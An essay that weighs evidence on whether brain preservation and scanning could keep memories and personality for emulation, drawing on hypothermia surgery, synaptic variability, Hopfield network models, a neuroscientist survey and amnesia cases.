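Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*, found cognitive deficits in about 40% of 170 patients four weeks after arrests of under 20 minutes. They counted a deficit if a patient's score fell by at least one standard deviation in any of five areas, which is a low threshold. If each score had a 10% probability of falling that much by chance alone, independently of the others, 41% of patients would be counted as having a deficit (1 − 0.9⁵).

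This analysis also did not include patients who had surgery without an arrest. Chau, Friedman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, compared patients with and without an arrest and found deficits in 11 of 29 (38%) and 13 of 33 (39%), respectively. Heart surgery itself is therefore a likely cause of the deficits. If stopping brain activity erased memories, the most deeply cooled patients in Hughes and colleagues' analysis should also have had the highest rate of deficits, but their rate was 37%, compared with 42 to 43% in the warmer groups.

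These studies make it very unlikely that long-term memories depend on continuous, coordinated brain activity. They do not distinguish between the other candidates, because synapses, ion channels, marks on DNA and the nets around neurons could all survive half an hour in the cold.

### How silent is silent?

A flat EEG does not mean that every neuron has stopped, as Aurelia Song, who runs the brain-preservation company Nectome, discusses in an earlier essay, *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough*. Stecker and colleagues stimulated the wrists of cooled patients with currents 10 to 50 times as strong as a normal nerve signal. The responses faded before they reached the cortex, so long-distance communication had evidently failed. But the essay also cites recordings in which single neurons still fired when stimulated until they cooled to about 12°C on average, and in some cases to 4°C.

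At 17.8°C, then, many neurons could probably still have fired if stimulated. Neurons need different concentrations of ions inside and outside the cell to fire, because the flow of ions down these gradients produces the spike. The surgical evidence therefore shows that memory survives the loss of coordinated activity, but it is not a clear test of whether memory survives the loss of the gradients, which chemical preservation destroys.

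A few accidents have involved lower temperatures. In 1999 the radiologist Anna Bågenholm became trapped under ice while skiing in Norway, and her body cooled to 13.7°C. Nautilus' *Can the Brain Survive Cryonic Sleep?* reports that she made a near-full recovery. Song's essay mentions the loss of some immediate short-term memory but no lasting brain damage. Nobody was recording her brain activity under the ice, so we can only infer from her temperature that it stopped. If new experiences need time to leave a lasting trace, we would expect her to lose her most recent memories. An emulation might similarly lack memories of the original person's last minutes or hours.

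### A pause in protein production

A preserved brain also stops making proteins. Animal experiments suggest that an established memory can survive this for a while. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a 1984 review of studies in which researchers used drugs to temporarily block protein production in animals. The drugs disrupted memory if given during training or shortly afterwards, but did not affect recall if given six or more days later.

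How much this rules out depends on how long the relevant molecules last. Suppose a drug stopped all production for 12 hours:

| Half-life of the molecule | Share lost in 12 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.98% |
| 3 days (about that of CaMKII) | 11% |
| 9.5 days (about that of PSD95) | 4% |

An established memory could not depend on the first kind of molecule unless something else recorded how much of it to rebuild. The other two kinds would hardly be affected. In the two-state equation for a self-activating kinase, a synapse recovers even after losing a quarter of its active molecules, so a pause in production of this length would not change the synapse's state. Real drugs block production only partly, so the actual test is even milder.

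The experiments therefore show that memories don't depend on constant protein production from hour to hour, but they could still be held by molecules that renew themselves over weeks. That fits the effect of ζ-stat, which disrupts old memories by acting on PKMζ itself rather than on the supply of new proteins. This is fairly good news for scanning, because a molecular state that lasts through a 12-hour pause is still present when the brain is preserved, although the scan has to be able to detect it.

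### Synapses that change shape in the cold

Cold can alter the structures thought to hold memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe an experiment on slices of mature hippocampus in which dendritic spines disappeared when the tissue was cold and reappeared in the same locations when it warmed up. If the same thing happens in patients cooled for surgery, their memories survive a period without many of their spines. Something besides the spines, such as the axon terminals on the other side of the synapse, would then have to preserve where the synapses belong and guide the spines' return.

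Spines in a living brain may be sturdier. In *Dendritic Spines and Pre-Synaptic Boutons Are Stable Despite Local Deep Hypothermic Challenge*, researchers cooled a patch of cortex in living mice to about 22°C for four hours and then rewarmed it, and the spines and axon terminals remained stable. Song takes this as evidence that synapses survive the cooling used in surgery, but 22°C is warmer than most deep hypothermia, and the rest of the mouse stayed at 37°C with its heart beating. Whether a patient's spines disappear during circulatory arrest is still unknown. The slice experiment suggests fixing a brain before cooling it deeply, because otherwise many of its spines might be missing from the scan.

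Hibernating animals go through larger changes. *Pronounced Neuroplasticity in the Primary Visual Cortex of the 13-Lined Ground Squirrel* reports that dendrites in the visual cortex were shorter and less branched during torpor, the cold, inactive state of hibernation, and recovered as the animals came out of it. Torpor does not always have this effect. *Torpor enhances synaptic strength and restores memory performance in a mouse model* found no loss of dendrites or spines in the hippocampus of mice after a single bout.

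Studies of whether memories last through hibernation have had conflicting results. In 2001 Eva Millesi and colleagues reported that European ground squirrels that had hibernated remembered tasks from the previous summer less well than squirrels kept awake. In 2011 Ireneusz Ruczyński and Björn Siemers found no such loss in bats that had learned where to find food in a maze. The bats' memories evidently did not need an active, warm brain throughout the winter. But nobody tracked both dendrites and memories in the same animals, so these studies can't show that a memory outlasts the branches that held it. The squirrels' poorer performance could also mean that some memories disappeared along with their synapses.

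The most complete stop in brain activity was in an experiment on the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco exposed young worms to a smell, which changes how they respond to that smell as adults. They then cooled the worms to a glass-like solid, revived them and found that the learned response was still there. Neurons cannot fire at such low temperatures and chemical reactions practically stop, so this memory, at least, can last without continuous activity or metabolism. However, a changed response to one smell is far simpler than a human memory of an event, and nobody has cooled a whole mammal in this way and revived it.

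### Why survival does not make a memory readable

In all of these experiments, the same brain that stored the memory also recalls it. A rewarmed patient still has every receptor, ion channel and DNA mark, and these start working again whether or not anyone understands them. Someone who builds an emulation has only what the scan recorded and what neuroscientists can explain about it.

Song's proposed standard for preservation helps to separate the problems. It requires that if two people would behave differently in some lasting way, their preserved brains must differ physically. In her example, two people are identical except for one letter of a memorised 26-character passphrase, and their preserved brains should still differ. In mathematical terms, preservation should be an injective function, one that never turns two different inputs into the same output.

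An emulation needs more than that, because its builders have only a scan of the preserved brain. Even if preservation keeps every difference, the scan may lose some. For example, an electron microscope could produce the same image of two synapses that differ only in how many of their kinases are active. If the scan does record a difference, the builders must still know how it affects the neuron's behaviour. Evidence from revived patients and worms doesn't show whether a scan can record these differences or whether anyone can interpret them.

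### What aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation keeps and loses

Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation is the main candidate for P. Technicians pump glutaraldehyde, a small molecule that links proteins together, through the blood vessels. According to Song, it enters cells within seconds, and after about a minute the inside of each cell sets into a gel that holds nearly everything in place. Technicians then add antifreeze chemicals and cool the brain until it becomes a glass, without forming ice crystals that would tear it apart. The brain cannot work again without repair, so the method is useful only if future technology can repair the tissue or extract the information.

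Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues say the method preserves the connectome, along with the shapes and positions of the brain's non-neuronal cells. They expect it to also preserve the composition and distribution of proteins, fats, carbohydrates, DNA and RNA. The method stops all activity and dissipates the electrical and chemical gradients across membranes.

Several kinds of evidence support the claim about structure and proteins. Researchers have photographed a stretch of dendrite in a living mouse, fixed the brain and found the same spines again with an electron microscope. Song cites a study that used antibodies to locate 62 kinds of protein inside fixed synapses. Another study compared fixed and frozen rat tissue and detected no difference in total protein. Its title also reports that phosphate marks on proteins survived, which would matter if a memory were stored in the number of kinases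 that carry one. But that study used a different aldehyde, and a bulk measurement cannot show that each synapse kept its own marks. Some comparisons have found that aldehydes distort fine structure compared with very rapid freezing, although more recent work found similar measurements with both methods.

Song argues that a memory could survive the loss of a protein, because the systems that maintain a synapse carry overlapping information. If the receptors disappeared, for example, the amount of PSD95 or the size of the spine would still indicate how many there had been. This is plausible for a synapse's overall strength but less certain for finer differences, since nobody knows which of them matter. Song says she is biased in favour of preservation.

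The missing gradients are probably a smaller problem than the missing activity might seem to be. An emulation could use typical gradients for each type of neuron, measured in other brains, unless differences in gradients between individual neurons hold part of a memory.

All this assumes that the preservation procedure is done well. Outside the laboratory, people usually die before preservation begins, and the time without blood flow can kill cells and destroy synapses.

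### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie asked neuroscientists whether a preserved brain would still contain its memories. Their survey ran from August to October 2024 and drew 312 responses, though only 230 people completed every mandatory question. Of the responses, 33 came from researchers who had published on engrams or related topics (12.1% of those with working email addresses), and 279 came from people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience (7.3%). The results therefore mostly reflect the COSYNE group.

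The question may have increased agreement (70.5%) that memory lies mainly in connectivity and synaptic strength by first describing this view and citing a review paper that supports it.

Fewer respondents thought that such a memory could be read. When asked whether someone could in theory read at least one specific memory, such as a route through a maze, from a static snapshot of an entire brain, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. The snapshot included every biomolecule, so poor image resolution was not the only reason for doubt. Asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity, 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states, and 15.2% chose chemical and electrical gradients.

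The demand for recordings doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence from cold surgery. Even if a memory is entirely structural, an outsider could still need a recording to interpret that structure, because it might show how a particular neuron responds to its inputs, information the neuron itself doesn't need in order to work.

Most respondents thought that reading a memory would require cell structures of around 500 nanometres but not the atomic details of molecules. There was no clear boundary between those scales, but a majority said that it would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which an ordinary electron microscope scan would mostly miss.

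The survey's median estimate was a 41% chance that a brain successfully preserved with aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Few respondents gave an answer near that median, because most answers clustered around either about 10% or about 75%. The median was 30% among the engram researchers and 50% among the conference group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

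The median estimate was a 40% chance that an emulation would reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour if its builders had a structural map of the animal's brain and recordings only from other members of the species. The median rose to 62% if they also had recordings from the same animal. However, only the second question specified a complete map at or below the critical scale, so better structural data may account for part of the increase.

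The 40% for emulation is puzzling. It should be clearly lower than the 41% for decoding, because reproducing an animal's memories in an emulation takes far more information than decoding a few of them. The closeness of the two figures suggests either that respondents thought of preservation as all or nothing, or that many of their numbers were rough guesses.

Respondents also estimated, for each of three species, when someone would first emulate a member of that species. The table shows the median year by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that this would have happened.

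| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human emulation are approximate because the survey offered a fixed list of years, which jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. An answer of 2125 could therefore mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. About one in ten respondents gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever existing.

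The people who ran the survey have a stake in the subject. Kendziorra heads Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that offers preservation, McKenzie works for the non-profit Oregon Brain Preservation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing for the abolition of death. CryoDAO, a research association with Kendziorra on its board, funded the survey. The researchers' invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited self-selection by enthusiasts, and they published the questions and responses. But they also chose the background information they gave respondents, and asked respondents to assume that the preservation had worked.

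The results are good evidence that many neuroscientists take the idea seriously and that the field has no settled view, but much weaker evidence about whether the memories are there. Self-rated expertise in memory, preservation or neural modelling was not significantly related to the estimates for decoding memories, which suggests that nobody in the sample had decisive knowledge that the others lacked. Researchers could gain such knowledge by training each animal on one of two tasks, preserving the animals' brains and asking a separate team to work out from the scans alone which task each animal had learned.

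## How much synaptic detail can be lost without losing the memory?

DNA is a clear counterexample to the stability argument's conclusion that an emulation need not copy whatever the brain replaces. Dividing cells build new strands from fresh material, and repair enzymes cut out and replace damaged stretches. The sequence still has to stay exact, because changing a single base can alter a protein, as in sickle-cell disease. We therefore can't infer from the turnover of the material how rough a copy of the sequence could be.

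Synapses also keep a state while their molecules are replaced within hours. Gray, Weimer and colleagues (2006), in *Rapid Redistribution of Synaptic PSD-95 in the Neocortex In Vivo*, tagged PSD95 in mice with a protein that glows only after a flash of light. They lit up single spines and timed how fast the glow left. A molecule typically stayed in a spine for 22 to 63 minutes in young mice and about 100 minutes in adults, then moved to other spines. Yet in the young mice, PSD95 clusters that were large one day tended to be large the next, with a correlation of 0.71. Large clusters captured more of the passing molecules and held them longer, which helps explain how a cluster keeps its size while its molecules are replaced.

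Variation in the cluster's size helps indicate how precisely a scan must measure it, but the speed of this exchange does not.

### What natural fluctuation can show

If a synapse's size changes by 20% in a week and the memory survives, measuring that size to within 1% seems pointless. This argument is better than the one from turnover because it concerns the quantity a scan would record.

Spines in living mice change size from day to day. Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, measured such changes in cultured rat neurons by imaging fluorescent PSD95, a gauge of synapse size, every 30 minutes. Over two days, the difference between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37% of its mean size, about as much as LTP changes synapses in brain slices. When a drug stopped the neurons from firing, the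 difference fell only to about 23%, so much of the change did not need activity.

Dvorkin and Ziv also looked for pairs of synapses that one axon formed on the same neuron. Both synapses receive the same spikes and share a receiving cell, so a learning rule that depends on the activity of the sending and receiving cells should change them in the same way. In the first set of experiments, the paired synapses grew and shrank together only slightly more than unrelated synapses (average correlations of 0.17 and 0.06). Overall, Dvorkin and Ziv attributed about 40% of the changes in size to a synapse's particular history of activity, 10% to processes affecting the whole cell and 50% to spontaneous changes at the individual synapse.

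These cultures held no known memory, so they cannot show that a memory survives such changes. Animals remember things while their synapses fluctuate, but that does not prove that an equally large scanning error would be harmless.

The main objection is that natural fluctuations may be coordinated so that the memory survives. Suppose a neuron's response to a familiar face depends on the sum of two synapses with strengths 6 and 4. If both drift to 5, the sum is still 10, so the response stays the same. Someone who watched only one synapse would see a change of 17% or 25% and might conclude that errors of that size do no damage. But a scan that misreads each synapse independently could make errors of the same sizes and return 5 and 3, which add up to only 8.

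Scanning errors also add to the fluctuations already present in the brain. If the two are independent, their squares add, so a natural variation of 20% and a scanning error of 20% make a total of √(20² + 20²), or about 28%. That could be enough to destroy a memory that survives 20% variation.

It is hard to tell whether real fluctuations are coordinated. Rais and Wiegert found that a dendrite's total response stayed steady while the responses of its spines came and went. Coordination would produce this result, but so would averaging over many spines. Comparing pairs of synapses doesn't show whether they are coordinated either, because if 1,000 equally variable synapses kept their total perfectly constant, the average correlation between any two would be only −1/999, far too small to detect. A more direct test would be to disturb many synapses at random in a trained animal and measure how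 large a disturbance makes it forget.

### Independent errors and shared errors

The damage that errors do depends heavily on whether they are independent from synapse to synapse. Suppose that storing a memory makes each of 1,000 synapses one unit stronger. Their total strength is then 1,000 units higher.

Now suppose that the scan makes an independent error at each synapse, with a standard deviation of one unit. At a single synapse, the error is as large as the signal, and a guess based on that synapse alone would be right only 69% of the time. In the total, however, most of the errors cancel:

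standard deviation of the total = √1,000 × 1 ≈ 32 units

separation = 1,000 / 32 ≈ 32 standard deviations

The two cases would be easy to tell apart. Even with an error of 10 units per synapse, the totals would be 3.2 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them would give the wrong answer only about 6% of the time.

If the scan instead reads every synapse one unit too low, a stored memory produces exactly the total expected when there is no memory. Adding synapses does not help, because the error grows as fast as the signal. Even weakly correlated errors can do a lot of damage. If one-unit errors have a correlation of 0.06 between any two synapses, the standard deviation of the total rises from 32 units to 247, and the separation falls from 32 standard deviations to 4.

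Shared errors are easy to make, because tissue may shrink during preparation or software may consistently draw the outlines of spines too tightly. Researchers can correct such an error if they can measure it, for example by imaging the same spines before and after preparation. A uniform shift would also cancel out for a memory if learning strengthened half of the synapses and weakened the other half, and recall depended on the difference between the halves. An error that affected one type of synapse more than another would still be harmful.

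### Keeping only the sign of each weight

In the example, the synapses hold a single memory. The Hopfield network, a standard mathematical model of memory, shows what happens when many memories share the same synapses. It has N neurons, each connected to all the others and each either active (+1) or inactive (−1). A memory is a pattern of active and inactive neurons. To store P patterns, the network gives the connection between neurons i and j the weight

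W(i,j) = x₁(i)x₁(j) + x₂(i)x₂(j) + … + x_P(i)x_P(j)

where x₁(i) is the state of neuron i in the first pattern, and so on. Each pattern adds 1 to the weight if the two neurons are in the same state and subtracts 1 if they are in opposite states. During recall, each neuron repeatedly adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the result as its new state. If the network starts close enough to a stored pattern, it settles at or very near that pattern, provided that P is below about 0.14N, the limit cited by Goldt, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity*. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore hold about 140 random patterns.

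Now replace every weight with its sign, so that +2 and +30 both become +1. With 140 patterns, a full weight carries about 4.6 bits of information, and its sign carries only 1. The loss of capacity is much smaller. During recall, the input that supports the right pattern competes with interference from the others, and for large networks the ratio of signal to interference is

full weights: √(N/P)

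signs only: √(2N/πP)

The sign-only network reaches the same ratio with 2/π, or 64%, as many patterns, so its limit is roughly 0.09N. The exact limit will be a little different because this estimate ignores how mistakes in some neurons cause mistakes in others. Discarding almost four-fifths of the information in each weight reduces the capacity by only about a third.

Whether the memories survive depends on how many patterns the network stored. If it stored 50, the sign-only copy should still recall all of them. If it stored 140, the copy would be well over its limit. An overloaded Hopfield network can recall almost none of its patterns, so the copy would lose far more than the 50 or so that exceed its limit. Nobody knows how close a human brain comes to its own limit.

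The model also differs from a brain, where each neuron connects to only a small share of the others and an excitatory synapse cannot become inhibitory. The closest equivalent of a weight's sign would therefore be whether a synapse is strong or weak. To account for these differences, Goldt and colleagues studied a version with only positive weights and many missing connections. They asked whether an outside observer could work out the stored patterns from a noisy map of the weights, where the noise includes errors in measuring spines and the imperfect match between spine size and synaptic strength.

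In their set-up, each pattern's contribution to a weight is about 1/√N of the noise, or around 1% in a network of 10,000 neurons. The observer can still recover a pattern because there are about N² weights from which to infer its N values. But a classic analysis of a closely related problem found a sharp noise threshold, above which the standard method returns something unrelated to the original pattern. Extra blur in a scan might therefore do little harm up to a point and then make the memory unreadable.

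### How many sizes can be told apart?

The estimate of 26 distinguishable synaptic strengths also comes from paired synapses. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol and colleagues reconstructed every synapse in a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. They looked for spines on the same dendrite that received input from the same axon. If the activity of the two cells determines the size of a synapse, these spines should be the same size, and any difference shows how imprecise the process is.

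The analysis included ten usable pairs and seven more from two other rats. The standard deviation of the two head volumes in a pair was typically 8.3% of their mean, for small spines as well as large ones. For spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, the figure was 39%.

The spines' volumes covered a 60-fold range. The team divided this range into levels, spaced so that 69% of the spines belonging to a level would fall inside its own interval:

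number of levels = ln 60 / ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

The figure 1.015 is used because 69% of a bell curve lies within 1.015 standard deviations of the mean. Requiring 95% instead would leave only about 14 levels, or 3.9 bits, in the same data.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the block with a method that avoids the choice. They sorted 288 spines by size and grouped the smallest with every spine that matched it as closely as a typical pair did. The next spine started a new group, and so on. (The typical mismatch was 12%, up from 8.3%. Their formula for the standard deviation can account for the rise, because for pairs it gives a result 1.41 times as large as the simplest formula does.) This produced 24 groups, with a standard error of 5.4. Each spine would carry 4.59 bits if spines were spread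 evenly over the groups, but some sizes were more common, which reduced the figure to 4.1.

The new method is much less sensitive to extreme values. Adding one very large spine from another data set raised the new method's count from 24 to 25, but raised the old method's count to 39. Both estimates depend on a handful of pairs from largely the same tissue, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

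Paired synapses in the cortex match less well. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) mapped the connections between 334 neurons of one type in the visual cortex of a mouse. In 160 cases, one neuron contacted another through exactly two synapses, and the correlation between the sizes of the two spines was only 0.42. The data fitted a model in which each spine is either "small" or "large", with some graded variation within each state. Large spines had about four times the volume of small ones. The model put both spines in the same state in 82% of the pairs. After accounting for state, the sizes of paired spines showed no remaining correlation, and two spines in the same state typically differed by a factor of about two.

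On this evidence, the shared history of two cortical neurons determines about one bit per synapse. Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect that spontaneous fluctuation causes much of the graded variation, in which case a scan could ignore it. But they also suggest that the variation could come from learning driven by signals in one small part of a neuron. Two synapses on different branches would then differ because they had stored different information, which a scan that ignored the variation would lose.

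The number of useful levels probably also varies across the brain, so neither 26 nor two can be assumed to apply everywhere. Paired synapses in the dentate gyrus do not match as closely as those in CA1, and the two-state pattern disappeared when Dorkenwald and colleagues included synapses from other kinds of neurons.

The receiving neuron also can't easily detect a synapse's precise average strength, because the synapse often fails to release transmitter. Bartol and colleagues calculated that if a synapse releases transmitter for one spike in five, averaging out this randomness to within 8.3% takes 581 spikes, or almost ten minutes at one spike per second. People usually recall things much faster than that, so the brain must combine signals from many synapses during recall. In an emulation, combining these signals would also average out independent scanning errors.

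*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that counting a synapse's possible states gives only an upper bound on how much memory it can store. An ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach that bound, but a network that has to recall memories through its own activity gets less. A Hopfield network, for example, stores 0.14N patterns of N bits each in about N² weights, or 0.14 bits per weight, even though each weight has enough distinguishable values for 4.6 bits.

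### How well does size predict strength?

An emulation needs the strength of each synapse, but an electron microscope measures its size. The University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength* describes how Simone Holler and colleagues compared the two directly in 2021. They put electrodes into pairs of neighbouring neurons in slices of mouse cortex, made one neuron fire and measured the response in the other. They then filled both cells with dye, traced their branches and measured the synapses between them with an electron microscope. Larger synapses produced stronger responses. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as evidence that, when two neurons share several synapses, the total size of those synapses roughly predicts the strength of the whole connection.

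Estimates of the correlation between spine size and synaptic strength vary widely. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* uses a correlation of 0.88 between a spine's volume and the conductance of its synapse. But that figure comes from anatomy, on the assumption that conductance is proportional to the area of the postsynaptic density. In living mice, Rais and Wiegert found a correlation of 0.27 between the volume of a responsive spine and the size of its calcium signal. Calcium is an indirect and noisy measure of strength, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.27.

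A high correlation can still leave a lot of uncertainty about each synapse. If size and strength both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the information that one gives about the other is

bits = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation. At 0.88, this comes to about 1.1 bits, and at 0.27, to 0.05. Even a perfect measurement of size would then reveal little more than whether the synapse is strong or weak. To learn 4.7 bits about strength from size, researchers would need a correlation above 0.999. The 26 sizes are therefore not 26 known strengths.

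Part of the uncertainty comes from the sending side of the synapse. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes recordings from rat cortex in which connection strength varied 20-fold but depended only weakly on the number of synapses per connection. Simulations suggested that the variation came mainly from differences in the probability of transmitter release. Larger synapses tend to release transmitter more reliably, so a scan captures some of this variation, but not the part that is independent of size.

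If errors of this kind are independent, they would largely cancel when a neuron adds up many inputs. A wrong formula for converting size into strength is a more serious problem, because it shifts the estimates for many synapses in the same direction. The right formula also isn't the same for every synapse. *Structure–function relation of the developing calyx of Held synapse in vivo* reports that strength at a giant synapse in the brainstem of young rodents rises with roughly the cube root of the contact area, so doubling the area adds only about 27% to the strength.

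The formula can change even within one type of neuron. *miR‐124‐dependent tagging of synapses by synaptopodin enables input‐specific homeostatic plasticity* found that silencing cultured neurons changed the relationship between the size of their synapses and the number of AMPA receptors in them. If something similar happens in a brain that has been inactive through illness or anaesthesia before preservation, a formula derived from healthy tissue could be wrong for millions of synapses. Molecular annotation could help by counting receptors directly. It might take less work to count them only in small samples from each region and use those counts to correct the formula for the rest.

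### One memory or a lifetime of them

A single memory spread over many synapses can survive large independent errors, but synapses that hold a lifetime of memories can tolerate less error. In the example with 1,000 synapses, suppose the same synapses also hold other memories, each of which has moved every synapse up or down by one unit at random. These other memories add noise when reading the first. With M other memories and a scanning error of e units per synapse, the expected totals for "stored" and "not stored" are √(1,000/(M + e²)) standard deviations apart. The table shows how often a threshold halfway between the two totals would give the wrong answer.

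| Other memories in the same synapses | No scanning error | Error of 1 unit | Error of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | practically 0% | 6% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 200 | 13% | 13% | 18% |

An error of one unit makes almost no difference in any row. Where many memories overlap, the interference between them is already far larger than this error, so measuring the synapses more finely would gain nothing. This result holds for a lifetime of memories as well as for one, which supports the hope that a rough value for each synapse is enough.

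When 50 other memories share the same synapses, the larger error raises the risk of losing any one memory from 1.3% to 10%. An experimenter who wants to show that a scan can reveal one particular memory might accept that risk, but a person with 10,000 such memories would lose about 1,000 of them instead of 130. So decoding a single memory from a preserved brain would be weak evidence that the same scan could support an emulation of the whole person.

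Coarse synapses can still support a large memory if the brain learned with them from the start. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated how much information a network can store when its synapses have only a few possible strengths. With numbers of synapses per neuron comparable to those in biology, it could store about as much as a network with continuous strengths. This result applies to networks whose learning rules suit their coarse synapses. It does not show that a brain that learned with finely graded synapses would keep its memories if researchers rounded off the strengths afterwards, as in the sign-only Hopfield network.

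In networks whose synapses have a limited number of strengths, new memories also gradually overwrite old ones. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* describes how storing more patterns weakens the synaptic changes left by an earlier one. We can't tell how quickly this happens from the amount of information stored per synapse alone. According to *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime*, the settings that preserve a pattern through the most later learning don't necessarily store the most information per synapse.

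If the brain works in a similar way, its oldest memories have the least margin for error, so a blurred scan would destroy them first. An emulation might then remember last year well but have lost much of the person's childhood, except for memories that the person had strengthened again by recalling them often.

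## What carries personality, and does copying it need different data?

An emulation that lacked many of the original person's childhood memories might still be as cheerful, stubborn or shy as that person. That depends on what carries personality in the brain, and on whether a scan made to capture memories would capture that too.

Psychologists usually describe personality using traits, which are fairly stable patterns of thinking, feeling and behaving. The most widely used model has five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, low mood and volatility). People normally rate themselves on a questionnaire. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) explains that ratings by friends and family tend to give similar results. It calls the five traits a useful description rather than a ground truth, since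 studies in other languages and cultures often find different groupings. We therefore shouldn't expect the brain to have five corresponding parts.

### How stable are traits?

One measure of stability is whether people keep their rank, so that the most extraverted members of a group are still the most extraverted years later. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 longitudinal studies. Over 6.7 years, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), which drew on newer data from 178,503 people, also found that stability rises until young adulthood, but found little increase after 25.

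These correlations understate the stability of the traits themselves, because questionnaires measure traits with some error. If random error limits the reliability of each score to 0.85, a measured correlation of 0.74 implies a true one of about 0.87 (0.74/0.85). But that is over only 6.7 years. If the true correlation fell by the same factor every 6.7 years, it would be about 0.66 after 20 years. It would fall less if some causes of a trait never changed.

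Average trait levels also change with age. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) analysed eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants and found that, over a lifetime, the five traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health or income, and often more. Both average levels and rank order matter for judging emulations. If a fault made every emulated person more anxious by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same and their scores would still correlate perfectly with the originals' scores.

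### Why has nobody found the engram of a trait?

Experiments that tag a memory's engram start from a particular event, such as a foot shock. A personality trait develops over years and is partly inherited, so there is no single moment at which to tag the cells.

Personality may also have no separate record in the brain. *Beyond Memory*, an essay on brain preservation, argues that traits are patterns spread across the systems for emotion, motivation and self-control. On this view, a person's shyness lies in how those systems respond to a party invitation, not in a stored fact that the person looks up before avoiding the party. The argument is philosophical rather than experimental, but it fits the genetic evidence that a trait has thousands of small causes.

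People store descriptions of their own traits, but a description can persist after the trait has changed. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reviews such cases. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, rated her personality as it had been before her illness, while her daughter and her caregiver saw someone quite different. An emulation could make the same mistake. If it remembered being a patient person, it might sincerely report that it still was, even if it had changed, so its friends would be better judges of its personality.

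### Losing memories without losing character

Patients with profound amnesia can lose their memory for events but keep their personality. To treat the epilepsy of Henry Molaison, known as H.M., surgeons removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. He could no longer remember daily events, but *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* describes his personality as unimpaired.

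*Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012) describes two patients with amnesia. D.A. developed severe amnesia after a brain infection but remained warm, gregarious and funny. H.C. probably suffered a lack of oxygen when she was a week old, and she never developed normal memory for events. At 23 she was talkative, even-tempered and engaged to be married. Her case suggests that a distinctive character can form without a store of remembered events.

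Memory and personality are not completely separate. After a motorcycle accident, a third patient, K.C., lost all memory of personal events and changed from an extroverted thrill-seeker into a reserved man. His injuries were widespread, so the memory loss may not have caused the change. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) studied five men whose detectable damage was confined to the hippocampus. On seven-point scales, relatives rated the men an average of 2.4 points more easily overwhelmed and 2.0 points more dependent after their illness than before. Some of this change may result from constantly forgetting things.

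The five men also judged moral dilemmas differently. When killing one person would save several, they approved of the killing 34% of the time, compared with 65% for healthy men. They said they relied on gut feeling, and they rarely pictured the scene. An emulation with a damaged hippocampus might therefore keep its temperament but make different decisions.

These cases do not show that personality lies outside synapses. Amnesic patients keep most of their brain, including the synapses that hold their skills and general knowledge. Their traits could depend on synaptic strengths in the undamaged regions, which a whole-brain scan would record anyway.

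### Wiring shaped by development and experience

The best evidence that particular circuits matter to personality comes from damage outside the hippocampus. In the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, cells die in the frontal and temporal lobes, and people may become tactless, apathetic or indifferent to others while their memory is still fairly good. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, can have similar effects. McCormick and colleagues compared their five patients with hippocampal damage to seven earlier patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage. Irritability had risen by 2.1 points in the prefrontal group and 0.2 in the hippocampal group, although relatives of the two groups had used different rating scales.

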